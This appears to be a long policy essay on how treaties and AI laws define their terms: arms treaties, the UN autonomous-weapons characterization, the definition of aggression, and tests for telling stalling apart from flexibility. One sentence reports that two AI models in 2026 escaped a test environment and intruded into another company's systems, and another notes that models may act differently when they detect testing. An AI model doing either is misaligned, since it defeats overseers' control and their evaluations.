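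Definitions also explain only part of what happened to these treaties. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted missile defences that the treaty banned under any interpretation. The cases are better evidence of how a definition can fail. For example, the SS-19 shows that a weapon can enter service before negotiators have defined its category, and that they may then have to write the definition around it.

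### Counting missiles and counting models

Several of these treaties limit objects that people can count, such as missile silos, which stay in place and are visible from space. An AI model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it in minutes. Biological agents are the closest match, and the Ad Hoc Group's argument about self-replication applies to AI models too. A limit on the number of copies of a dangerous model would achieve little, because one copy can become a thousand by the next day.

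Training is more like a silo, because it happens in a particular place and takes a large amount of equipment. Soviet engineers got a much larger payload out of rebuilt silos, and AI developers get more capability out of the same compute each year. Silos and compute were easier to check than payload and capability, but they were weak proxies because engineers increased payload and capability faster than the proxies changed.

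A purpose criterion is harder to apply to AI. European legislators found in 2021 and 2022 that they could not classify a general-purpose model by purpose, because it has no particular one. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids this problem because its test is the purpose of whoever holds the biological agent. A law could similarly ban anyone from training or adapting a model to design weapons. But that test could not determine which developers must assess their models for risk, because nearly all developers have peaceful aims.

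A purpose criterion would also miss harm that nobody intended. In 2026, two of OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems, though no person intended them to. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention's drafters had no reason to consider such a case, because biological agents don't form plans of their own.

### States and companies

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so negotiators sometimes choose constructive ambiguity, which is wording that opposing parties can accept because each reads it differently. The word "heavy" worked this way in 1972. A legislature doesn't need a company's consent to regulate it, so it has less reason to leave a term open. But it may still need the votes of members who disagree with one another, as EU governments and the European Parliament disagreed over general-purpose AI.

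Domestic law also has better ways to settle disputes. If a developer and a regulator disagree about what counts as a frontier model, a court can decide the case and enforce its ruling. No court could have ruled on the SS-19, so the two governments could only argue, negotiate or leave the agreement. An undefined term is therefore more dangerous in a treaty than in a statute, and the arms treaties are a better guide to a future AI agreement between the United States and China than to the laws of California.

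### The speed of change

The chemical Schedules went unchanged for 23 years, and the first change took about 20 months from proposal to entry into force. That was quick by the standards of treaties. In AI, if developers need six times less compute each year to reach the same capability, as Epoch AI estimates, the amount needed would fall during those 20 months by a factor of

6^(20/12) ≈ 20

If a threshold is meant to track a fixed level of danger, one that was right when proposed would be about twenty times too high by the time it took effect. An AI treaty could copy the chemical convention's structure, but it would need a much faster way to amend its lists.

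The broad wording has stayed useful longer than the numbers. The biological ban covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, and the chemical ban covered both novichok poisonings. The drafters did not have to predict the technology, because each ban describes a purpose that has not changed. The best equivalent for AI would be to define the harm, such as substantial help with building a weapon, and to set compute thresholds under that definition to decide who has to report.

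### What inspectors can check

Zero yield is a simple legal limit on nuclear tests, but governments have accused one another of breaking it for years because the smallest explosions are so hard to detect. A low compute threshold in an AI treaty could lead to similar accusations. Outsiders may notice a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips, but a run a hundred times smaller looks like ordinary business activity.

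Within one country, a regulator is in a stronger position than an arms inspector. It can demand a company's training records and fine the company for false ones, while no one could make the Soviet Union hand over the files from Sverdlovsk. It can also test a model repeatedly, whereas a test explosion is over in an instant. Unlike a missile or a nerve agent, though, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

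## Why did it take over a decade to describe an autonomous weapon?

Governments first met at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, but they did not agree on a description of them until September 2026. Several governments already had their own definitions, which covered very different weapons. The talks also required consensus, so every government taking part, including some that wanted no new rules, had to accept the description.

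### National definitions

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive permits both kinds, but most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should update these definitions rather than replace them.

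British doctrine set a much higher bar in 2011, requiring an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction", which no machine of the time could do. Ministers could therefore promise not to develop autonomous weapons without giving up anything the armed forces had. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised this definition as out of step with those of other governments. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence instead opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets "without context-appropriate human involvement". The 2011 definition might now cover a drone running a current AI model, because such a drone can follow quite general instructions.

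In 2018 China told the UN talks that an autonomous weapon has five basic features: it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped once it starts, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used these features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and treated others as acceptable. Armies have little use for a weapon they can't switch off, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on this category would restrict China very little.

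The ICRC's definition, which it restated in 2021, covers weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A user switches the weapon on, but its sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that fits a general target profile. The user doesn't choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

Three weapons show how much these definitions differ. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships. In automatic mode, it fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, while a crew supervises. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. The third is a hypothetical swarm of drones that chooses its own targets and changes its tactics as it learns, though its commander can recall it.

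| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy searching for any radar | Learning swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| UK, 2011 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Only if it understands intent |
| UK, 2022 | Probably acceptable, as a crew supervises it | Depends on the limits its users set | Probably unacceptable |
| China's five features | Not covered, as the crew can stop it | Not covered, as it attacks only radars | Not covered, as its commander can recall it |
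| ICRC | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The United States and the ICRC classify all three weapons the same way but want very different rules. American officials use the definition to decide which weapons need a special review, whereas the ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. China's narrow list, by contrast, lets a government support a ban that would affect hardly any weapons. As in the EU negotiations over general-purpose AI, a government's definition is hard to understand without knowing what rule the government expects to use it in.

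The definitions also differ on whether an autonomous weapon must lack human control. The 2022 British wording and China's list require this, so every weapon they cover is objectionable by definition. The American and ICRC definitions cover both a supervised gun and an uncontrollable swarm, and leave the amount of control people must keep to separate rules.

### The consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Russia voted against it, and under the CCW's rule could have blocked it alone.

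The rule applies to procedure too. In March 2022 Russia objected to the agenda, so delegates had to hold that week's discussions informally. On 31 August 2026 Russia agreed to the rules for the final session on condition that campaign groups did not accuse any government, according to an automatic transcript of that day's debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

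According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which began in 2014. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) replaced them in 2017. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles but no definition. Their 2023 report added that any characterization should take account of future technology, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. This was sensible, but it gave delegations another reason to object to any particular wording.

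Later in 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by 2026. Delegates could now draft the content of an agreement without first deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of comments.

Progress was slow partly because the group seldom met. In den Bosch counted ten days of formal meetings in each year from 2024 to 2026, besides informal consultations. At that rate, the thirteen years from 2014 to 2026 would come to 130 days, or about six months of ordinary work.

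Campaigners blamed the consensus rule for the delay. Halfway through the mandate, Varella complained of "minority rule" in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (2024) and thought the group could hardly be further from a meaningful outcome. This was partly wrong, because the group agreed on a text two years later. How meaningful that text is depends largely on whether governments turn it into binding rules.

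### How the wording changed

The characterization is in paragraph 25 of the group's final report. The table compares it with two of the chair's drafts, beginning with *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts fit together | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" | Weapons and technological components "operating together" |
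| What the system does | Can identify, select and engage a target | Can identify, select and engage a target | Is capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| What people don't do | Intervene in these tasks as "a human operator" | Intervene as "a human operating the system" | Intervene as "a human being operating the system" |

The United States requested the change from "a human" to "a human being", arguing that "human" is normally an adjective. The other two changes could affect which weapons the text covers.

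### "Operating together"

An air-defence battery may depend on a radar several kilometres away, a satellite and a computer that combines their data. The characterization has to specify which of these are part of the weapon. Russia wanted it to cover systems whose sensors, controls and weapons are separate units. Israel worried that the phrase "functionally integrated" would also cover outside sources of information that only help a weapon to work, and suggested limiting the characterization to "integral" components. The United States also disliked the phrase and proposed "whose integrated functions enable the system" to attack.

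In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thinks the final phrase is looser than the one it replaced. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Under the old wording, Sari argues, the station was outside the weapon system because the weapon didn't need it. But the two could still be said to operate together. In a network where different sensors take turns finding and confirming targets, nobody may be able to say in advance which of them are part of the weapon.

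The chair made a separate proposal on paragraph 25 on 31 August, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. At that afternoon's meeting he defended the new phrase, saying that it "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids terms that delegations understood differently. The second claim weakens the first, because if delegations understood the old phrase differently, there was no single meaning to preserve. The new phrase seems closer to Russia's position than to Israel's, since separate units can clearly operate together.

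### "Capable of"

India and Israel wanted to describe autonomous weapons as "designed to" attack without human intervention, and China wanted the description to specify that they were designed to kill people. Norway answered that a designer's intention is hard to prove. Most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, which people can use for several purposes. The phrase "primarily designed to" in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons had already caused disputes, although India argued that "designed to" alone was different.

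The group chose "capable of". Before adoption, in den Bosch said for the record that he understood the characterization to depend on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. This means a government can't take a weapon outside the text by declaring that it built the weapon for something else.

Sari warns that, on a literal reading, a sensor could fall within the characterization merely because it is capable of contributing to an attack. Governments might then have to give it the legal review that new weapons require. This objection seems weaker than the one about "operating together", because "capable" describes the whole combination, which must include a weapon and be able to carry out the attack. It is still hard to decide which sensors are part of the combination.

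### "Identifying, selecting, and engaging"

The text covers only systems that can do all three of these things. Earlier drafts treated identifying a target as an alternative to selecting one, and Norway called the change a big concession. France explained on 31 August that if a machine performs only part of the process and a person does the targeting, the text does not cover the system and the ordinary law of war applies.

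South Africa proposed the wording "positively identify", so that the text would require some certainty about the target. Norway agreed that good identification is desirable but pointed out that the change would have excluded the worst weapons. A drone that can't tell a tank from a tractor would have fallen outside the characterization because it can't positively identify its target.

### "Loss of life"

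Governments had argued about the word "lethal" for years. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes a September 2025 session at which the chair revised the characterization of an autonomous weapon and delegates spent the following day on new wording from the ICRC. Austria objected that lethality is not a category in the law of war, which protects people from injury as well as death, and civilian buildings from destruction.

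By August 2026 Russia wanted the text to cover only systems that attack by "causing death to a person", because the group's mandate was for lethal weapons. The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force". Norway objected that nobody could classify a weapon under Russia's wording until someone had fired it and seen whether it killed anyone.

The final phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", is a smaller victory for Russia than it looks. A sub-paragraph deals with weapons that only injure people or damage objects, and the chair put on record that governments must read the two passages together. On his reading, "capable of" also applies to the phrase about loss of life, so a drone that could have killed a tank's crew is covered even if the tank turns out to be empty. The phrase excludes only weapons that can't kill anyone, which are rare.

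### Targets that people have chosen

The most disputed part of paragraph 25 was a sub-paragraph with two sentences. Under the first, a system is still covered if people design it or program it with a set of potential targets. Under the second, it is not covered if the personnel responsible for an attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". This distinction closely resembles the American one between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

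Pakistan thought the second sentence could cancel the first. Soldiers usually define a group of targets by what its members have in common, so "all tanks in this valley" might count as a specific group. The text would then not cover the weapons that had prompted the talks. The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" instead, which would have required someone to pick out each tank, but Russia rejected that wording.

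The chair kept "specific group" and said it means a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. A system is covered if people give it only a category and it works out which objects to attack. No delegation challenged this reading when he put it on record, and it answers most of Pakistan's objection. But the explanation is the chair's and does not appear in the paragraph, as a government that prefers a different reading could later point out.

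The results for the three weapons now depend on their orders:

| Weapon and order | Covered by paragraph 25? |
|---|---|
| Phalanx left in automatic mode to fire at any incoming missile | Yes, as it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft |
| Phalanx directed at four missiles that the crew has picked out | No |
| Harpy sent to find any radar in an area | Yes |
| Harpy sent against one known radar, circling for six hours until it switches on | No |
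| Swarm told to attack armoured vehicles in a valley | Yes |
| Swarm sent against 12 vehicles that a scout has reported | No |

The first row may surprise some governments. Norway understood that several of them wanted to exclude uncontroversial older weapons, including guns of this kind. On the chair's reading, the second sentence excludes a missile fired at a chosen ship but not a gun in automatic mode.

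Brazil's objection applies to the fourth row. During those six hours, the radar's crew might abandon it or a family might take shelter beside it, and nobody would check before the Harpy struck. Brazil proposed that the exclusion apply only if personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement." Switzerland supported this and Norway called it promising, but the chair mentions only the choice of target when explaining the final text.

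According to the chair, whether the text covers a system depends on what the system can do. But the table also shows that the same weapon is covered under one order and not under another, so an official who reviews a new weapon before buying it can't classify it from its capabilities alone.

Norway doubted that the relationship between the two sentences was clear, but was content to leave it as "constructive ambiguity" to resolve in later talks.

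### A description or a definition?

Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text "defining" these weapons. In its statement before adoption, Türkiye called paragraph 25 of the text "descriptive" and without prejudice to future understandings. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. The ICRC, which wants such a treaty, had called the July draft of the paragraph "a workable and principled definition" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

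Türkiye has the better reading of the text's present status. The text's last sub-paragraph allows governments to modify the characterization and to add or remove types of weapon, and the characterization imposes no duties that anyone could violate. Pakistan and Switzerland, which both favour negotiations, described the text much as Türkiye did.

The description may still be hard to change. Norway wanted broad wording in 2026 because it expected governments could narrow the scope later more easily than widen it. A government that wants to cover Brazil's circling munition, for example, will now have to persuade 127 others to reopen a compromise.

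### Human control and the deleted duties

Paragraph 25 is the first of about twenty paragraphs of "elements". The others describe weapons governments must not use, the control people must keep, and testing and accountability. Campaigners had long asked for "meaningful human control". The ICRC's paper refers to a requirement of "human judgement and control" in the July draft, while Türkiye's statement on the last day refers to "control and human judgment". In the second version, "human" describes only the judgment, so a government could argue that technical limits on the weapon count as control.

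Governments read even this wording differently. Cuba wanted meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life and thought choosing a target in advance was not enough. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

The ICRC also listed rules that were missing from the July draft. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", almost exactly the wording of the Mine Ban Treaty. It also wanted to limit the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that soldiers have borrowed can return to civilian use before the weapon strikes, which is very unlikely for a tank.

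More duties disappeared in the last week of talks. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair announced that he had deleted a paragraph that Austria said covered manufacturing, among other matters. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down". The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

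### The Review Conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 20 November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The proposal would probably have passed if the conference had decided by a two-thirds majority, which would have required 86 of its 128 parties.

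The UN talks on autonomous weapons make decisions by consensus. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

The conference extended the expert group's work on drafting a document until 2028, and the group's members will recommend whether that document should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group must therefore reach consensus on the question that the conference had just failed to agree on. Two weeks later, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the ICRC renewed its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

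### Were the definitions a delaying tactic?

Opponents of a treaty could have used the definition to avoid discussing rules, since there is always another unclear word to find. The length of the talks is consistent with this. So is Austria's complaint that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, which its delegate made in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting in September.

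But the governments that opposed binding rules did not always insist on a definition. In 2017 the United States told the group that it needed only a general understanding of these weapons, not a specific working definition. On 31 August 2026 the American delegate said that agreeing on a characterization would be "a tremendous advance", offered replacement wording and accepted the word "specific", which the delegation had previously considered redundant. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to prevent agreement on the paragraph, although the United States opposed a negotiating mandate eleven weeks later.

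Russia's stated objections don't depend on the definition, so rewording paragraph 25 wouldn't resolve them. At the preparatory meeting, after paragraph 25 had been agreed, Russia's delegate said that its position was unchanged. Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions, thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide how people should control them.

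Supporters of a treaty also prolonged the argument about definitions. Brazil, the ICRC and Norway all asked for changes on 31 August because they feared that dangerous weapons would fall outside the definition. Both sides expected duties to follow eventually, but nobody knew what they would be. Governments therefore had good reason to seek a narrow definition if they worried about their own arsenals, or a broad one if they worried about other countries' weapons. Much of the dispute over words such as "lethal" was probably about these future duties.

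The failure in November supports this explanation. If the missing description had been the main obstacle, agreement on it should have made a mandate much easier to reach, but opponents accepted the description and still refused the mandate. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining issues and asked for negotiations with a clear aim. Its warning was about the mandate, and the charge of delay fits the mandate better than it fits paragraph 25.

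Delegates needed some idea of which weapons they meant before they could write rules on testing or control, but a provisional description was enough. The group drafted all the other paragraphs while paragraph 25 was in dispute, and on 3 September the chair asked delegates to leave it aside while they went through the rest. Governments could therefore have started on the obligations years earlier with a rougher definition.

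## How can delay be told apart from flexibility?

In the talks on autonomous weapons, governments for and against a treaty spent years arguing over the same words, so an argument about a definition doesn't show whether someone is stalling or trying to get the rule right. Better evidence is what people gain by leaving a term open and what happens while it stays open.

### What people gain from an open term

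The most familiar reason to leave a term open is to reach an agreement through constructive ambiguity, wording that each side can read its own way. The Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* describes how Israel and Arab governments "papered over" fundamental disagreements this way. Israel and Egypt did so at Camp David in 1978. Time's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity* reported that letters accompanying the text spelled out some of the differences. In one, President Carter acknowledged that Israel would read "West Bank" as "Judea and Samaria".

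Ambiguity can hurt one side of an agreement more than the other. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia gave it security "assurances" in the Budapest Memorandum. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, argues that the drafters made the text ambiguous on purpose so that the signatories could achieve significant goals. Ukraine's obligation was clear, and the last warheads had left by 1996, but the other countries' obligations were much less clear and are still disputed.

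Troitskiy argues in *When is 'Enough' Enough?* that ambiguity can help parties finish a negotiation. His cases include the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine and the Iran nuclear deal. Neither settlement lasted, although the United States left the Iran deal partly over terms that were clear, such as the expiry dates for some limits.

Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, uses the water agreement between Israel and Jordan to study what happens after an ambiguous treaty is signed. In their 1994 peace treaty, the two countries promised to cooperate in finding Jordan another 50 million cubic metres of drinkable water a year. They gave a joint committee one year to write a plan, but they didn't settle where the water would come from, who would pay for it, or what would happen if the governments rejected the plan. Leaving these questions open made the treaty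 easier to sign, but it also made the promise harder to enforce.

Legislators can outvote their opponents, but they have their own reasons to be vague. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in the 1980s that legislators delegate decisions to agencies partly to shift the blame. A legislator who votes for a vague AI law can take credit for acting, then complain about the threshold the agency chooses.

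An open term also leaves the dispute to whoever interprets the law, which suits a party that expects a better result from them than from the legislature. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill that would have applied to cases already in court. Congress passed a new version in 1991 without settling whether it applied to those cases. Precedents conflicted, so each side could hope that judges would agree with it. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court thought the omission had probably been part of the compromise. It ruled in employers' favor that the new damages did not apply to pending cases, because courts presume that a statute like this one applies only to the future unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

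Finally, an open term can postpone a duty if the duty can't start until someone has defined the term. Critics who complain of delay usually mean this use of open terms.

### How a demand for precision can delay a rule

Insisting that a term be defined can delay a rule as effectively as refusing to define it, and someone who keeps asking for definitions looks careful rather than obstructive.

If negotiators have to agree on every term, a longer list makes agreement by the deadline less likely. If each term independently has a 90% chance of being settled in time, the chance of settling them all is about 73% with three terms (0.9³) and about 25% with 13 (0.9¹³). Russia asked for more than a dozen definitions in the biological weapons talks in 1995. Real negotiators trade one term for another, so the chances aren't independent, but a long list still gives an opponent more opportunities to hold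 up the talks.

The demand is often justified, especially in criminal law, because a court that can imprison people should be able to tell them beforehand what is illegal. Governments and lawyers have been trying to define "aggression" for a century, and both kinds of demand appear in that argument.

### Chamberlain and the definition of aggression

In 1927 the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN, passed a resolution against wars of aggression. On 16 November the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, confirmed to Parliament that Britain had asked for the words "of aggression" and that no definition of them existed (Hansard, 1927). He thought it "easier to recognise wars of aggression than to define them".

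Chamberlain gave his full reasons eight days later. He argued that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, so a rigid test might condemn the country that everyone knew to be the victim. An aggressor would study the test and take care to comply with it. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that a definition would be "a trap for the innocent and a sign-post for the guilty". He also quoted an Italian jurist, Vittorio Scialoja, who had remarked that an aggressor with a little diplomatic skill would arrange to be attacked.

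He had in mind the Geneva Protocol of 1924, which Britain had refused to sign. The League's existing rules required a unanimous vote of its Council to find that a country had broken them. The Protocol would have identified the aggressor through fixed presumptions, which the Council could set aside only by a unanimous vote. A single government could therefore block a correct finding under the existing rules or keep a wrong one in place under the Protocol.

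Ramsay MacDonald, the leader of the opposition, had offered a simple test, under which the aggressor was whoever refused to go to arbitration or to accept the result. Chamberlain proposed no wording of his own. He objected openly both to a definition and to the duty that came with it. He wanted the League to judge each quarrel once it knew the facts, and he disliked that the Protocol's sanctions would follow automatically and might commit the British navy.

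Later events partly support him. In 1933 the Soviet Union proposed a detailed definition and signed a convention based on it with several neighbours. Finland then joined the convention. In November 1939 the Soviet government accused Finland of shelling the village of Mainila, an incident that most historians think Soviet forces staged, and invaded four days later. The definition had not restrained the country that wrote it, but the accusation did not persuade the League, which expelled the Soviet Union within weeks.

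### From San Francisco to The Hague

At San Francisco in 1945, the UN's founders declined to define aggression, partly because they thought modern warfare made it too difficult to cover every case. The UN Charter still banned the use of force against other states, so the main duty applied without a definition. The judges at Nuremberg were also able to decide clear cases, convicting 12 German leaders of crimes against peace under a charter that did not define aggression.

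The UN was slow to define aggression. Wilmshurst recounts in *Definition of Aggression* that the International Law Commission failed to agree on a general definition in 1951, and that its specialist on the subject believed aggression "is not susceptible of definition". Two special committees also failed. In 1957 the General Assembly asked a third committee to work out when it would be appropriate to reconsider the question. That committee met in 1959, 1962 and 1965, and each time adjourned for two or three years unless a majority of its members asked to meet sooner. It was in session for 31 days between April 1959 and April 1967.

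A fourth committee, set up in 1967 after the Soviet Union asked the UN to hurry, met every year and finished in 1974. Wilmshurst attributes the long negotiations partly to the Cold War, but also to a real worry that any list of aggressive acts would be incomplete and misleading.

The General Assembly adopted the text on aggression by consensus on 14 December 1974. It begins with a broad definition and then lists examples, such as invasion and blockade. The Security Council can treat unlisted acts as aggression, and can decide that a listed act was not serious enough. This largely meets Chamberlain's objection, because the Council can still use its own judgment. But the definition does not bind the Council, which has almost never used it. Several governments also announced their own interpretations as they adopted it. The International Court of Justice has found it more useful, and in 1986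 treated the passage on sending armed bands into another country as part of customary law.

Governments disagreed again about how to define aggression in 1998, when they met in Rome to create the International Criminal Court. Some wanted the crime to cover only "wars of aggression", and others preferred the broader "acts of aggression" of 1974. They disagreed even more about whether the Security Council should have to find that aggression had occurred before the court could prosecute anyone. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression* (2023), governments compromised by listing the crime in the court's statute and leaving both questions to a later review conference. Until then, the court could not prosecute anyone for aggression.

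Negotiators agreed on a definition in February 2009, and the review conference in Kampala, Uganda, adopted it in June 2010. A leader commits the crime by causing a state to use force in a way that, by its "character, gravity and scale", manifestly violates the UN Charter. But the conference postponed the court's power again, requiring 30 ratifications, a further year's wait and another decision by the member states no earlier than 2017. The power took effect on 17 July 2018, exactly 20 years after the statute's adoption, and the missing definition can account for only the first 12 of those years.

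Even then, the court's reach was narrow. Member states had disagreed in 2017 over whom it could prosecute. The Coalition for the ICC's *Historic activation of the Crime of Aggression* says they excluded member states that had not ratified the amendments, along with their nationals. In July 2025 supporters tried to close such gaps, but the members put the proposal off until 2029. The most prominent opponents were France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan, according to Opinio Juris' *A Historic Chance Missed* (2025). The members' resolution, published by the Assembly of States Parties, also schedules a meeting in 2027 to take stock. These governments may have had sound objections to a wider reach for the court, but they could no longer rely on the vagueness of "aggression".

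Other governments have bypassed the court. *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”* (Anderson, 2026) reports that 36 states and the EU created a separate tribunal in May 2026 to deal with Russia's war against Ukraine.

### Four tests

The history of "aggression" suggests four questions that outsiders can answer without reading anyone's mind:

- Does any duty apply while the term is open?
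- Is someone responsible for defining it by a fixed date, and what happens if they don't?
- Do the people who object to a definition offer wording of their own?
- Do they accept the rule once the term is settled?

The question about duties deserves the most weight because it shows what the public loses by waiting. The UN Charter's ban on force applied throughout the decades when "aggression" had no definition, so the delay did limited harm, whereas the missing definition in the Rome Statute prevented any prosecution for aggression. A duty should count only if it is substantial. Otherwise, a law that required only a company's name and address until someone defined "frontier model" would pass this test.

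A deadline does little unless the rules also say what happens if it is missed. The UN committee of 1957 had members and meeting dates, but it kept waiting unless a majority objected. Under such a rule, anyone who prefers the existing situation can keep it by doing nothing. If an interim definition applies until a final one is agreed, people who dislike it have a reason to help write a better one.

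While talks are still going on, observers can ask anyone who objects to a definition what wording they would accept. Someone with a real concern can usually describe the case they want to exclude, even if they can't draft legal text. Chamberlain would do badly on this test if only wording counted, but he did propose letting the League's Council judge each case. An alternative like that should count as an answer if the decision-maker can actually decide. The Council needed unanimity, so his proposal was weaker than it sounded.

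Objectors can also stall by offering wording that they know others will refuse, or that covers nothing they own or plan to build. China's 2018 list of features for autonomous weapons raises that suspicion. But a small country or a startup may offer nothing because it has no lawyers to spare, so its silence is weak evidence of stalling.

The best check on objectors' stated reasons is whether they accept the finished rule, but this is only possible after the rule is written. The check is most informative when vagueness was the only objection they gave. If they also opposed the duties from the start, their continued opposition doesn't show whether their complaint about the definition was sincere. Chamberlain, for example, had said plainly that he disliked automatic sanctions, so he could have rejected a perfectly defined Protocol without contradicting himself.

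### The tests applied to AI

| Case | Duty in the meantime? | Who decides, and the default | Objectors' own wording? | Rule accepted once the term was settled? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of a general-purpose model | Yes, from August 2025 | Commission guidelines, then the courts | Some proposed codes of conduct instead | Largely untested | Mostly flexibility |
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Commission, with no deadline; the old number stays | Little evidence | Untested | Mixed |
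| EU high-risk duties after the 2026 omnibus | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | Several bodies; duties start on fixed dates | Little evidence | Not yet known | Delay with an end date |
| US executive order of 2023 | Yes, above an interim threshold | Commerce Department; the interim threshold stays | Little evidence | Untested before the order's revocation | Flexibility |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Legislature, after yearly advice; the old definition stays | Opponents won a narrower scope | Not yet known | Mixed |
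| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Only existing law | Expert group by 2028; no new rule if it fails | Yes, from both camps | No, opponents still refused a treaty mandate | Mixed on the definition, delay on the mandate |

The two threshold cases are mixed because keeping an old number affects companies differently. Developers above an outdated threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 still have duties, so they gain nothing from a delay in updating it. The delay does benefit a developer whose dangerous model falls below the threshold, at least in California, where officials can't designate the model individually.

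In most of the AI cases, there is little evidence to which the conduct tests can be applied. Much of the lobbying in Brussels took place in private meetings, where a company could have offered wording that outsiders never saw. The American laws are too recent for anyone to know whether their opponents would accept a better definition. Only the weapons talks have produced both a long public record and an agreed text. Even there the tests give conflicting results, because some opponents of a treaty helped write the description and then refused to negotiate on the basis of it.

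### The objection that nobody can know motives

Outsiders can't know why a drafter left a term open, which is a good reason not to judge delay by motive. A drafter who suspends every duty until someone defines a term has delayed the rule, and people are exposed to the same risk whether or not the drafter intended the delay.

Large groups seldom have a single motive. In Rome, delegates who wanted to prosecute aggression got it onto the court's list of crimes, while delegates who feared such prosecutions knew that none could begin until the crime was defined. Some of the latter may have hoped that it never would be, but the statute left the definition to a review conference, which adopted one. A procedure for settling a deferred question can therefore produce an answer even when some parties agreed to the deferral in order to stall.

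The November 2026 decision to extend the talks on autonomous weapons until 2028 also suited both the governments that want a treaty and those that don't. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while the campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The decision gives supporters time to draft a treaty, but it also gives opponents two more years without new rules, and the consensus requirement lets any one of them extend the wait.

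A delay isn't necessarily wrong, either. The benefits of waiting can outweigh the harms if lawmakers expect to learn something, but they should be able to say what they are waiting for. When EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, they pointed to missing standards, guidance and national authorities. Anyone can check in December 2027 whether these are in place, and a second postponement for the same reasons would be much harder to defend.

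## How can a term stay open while the rule stays enforceable?

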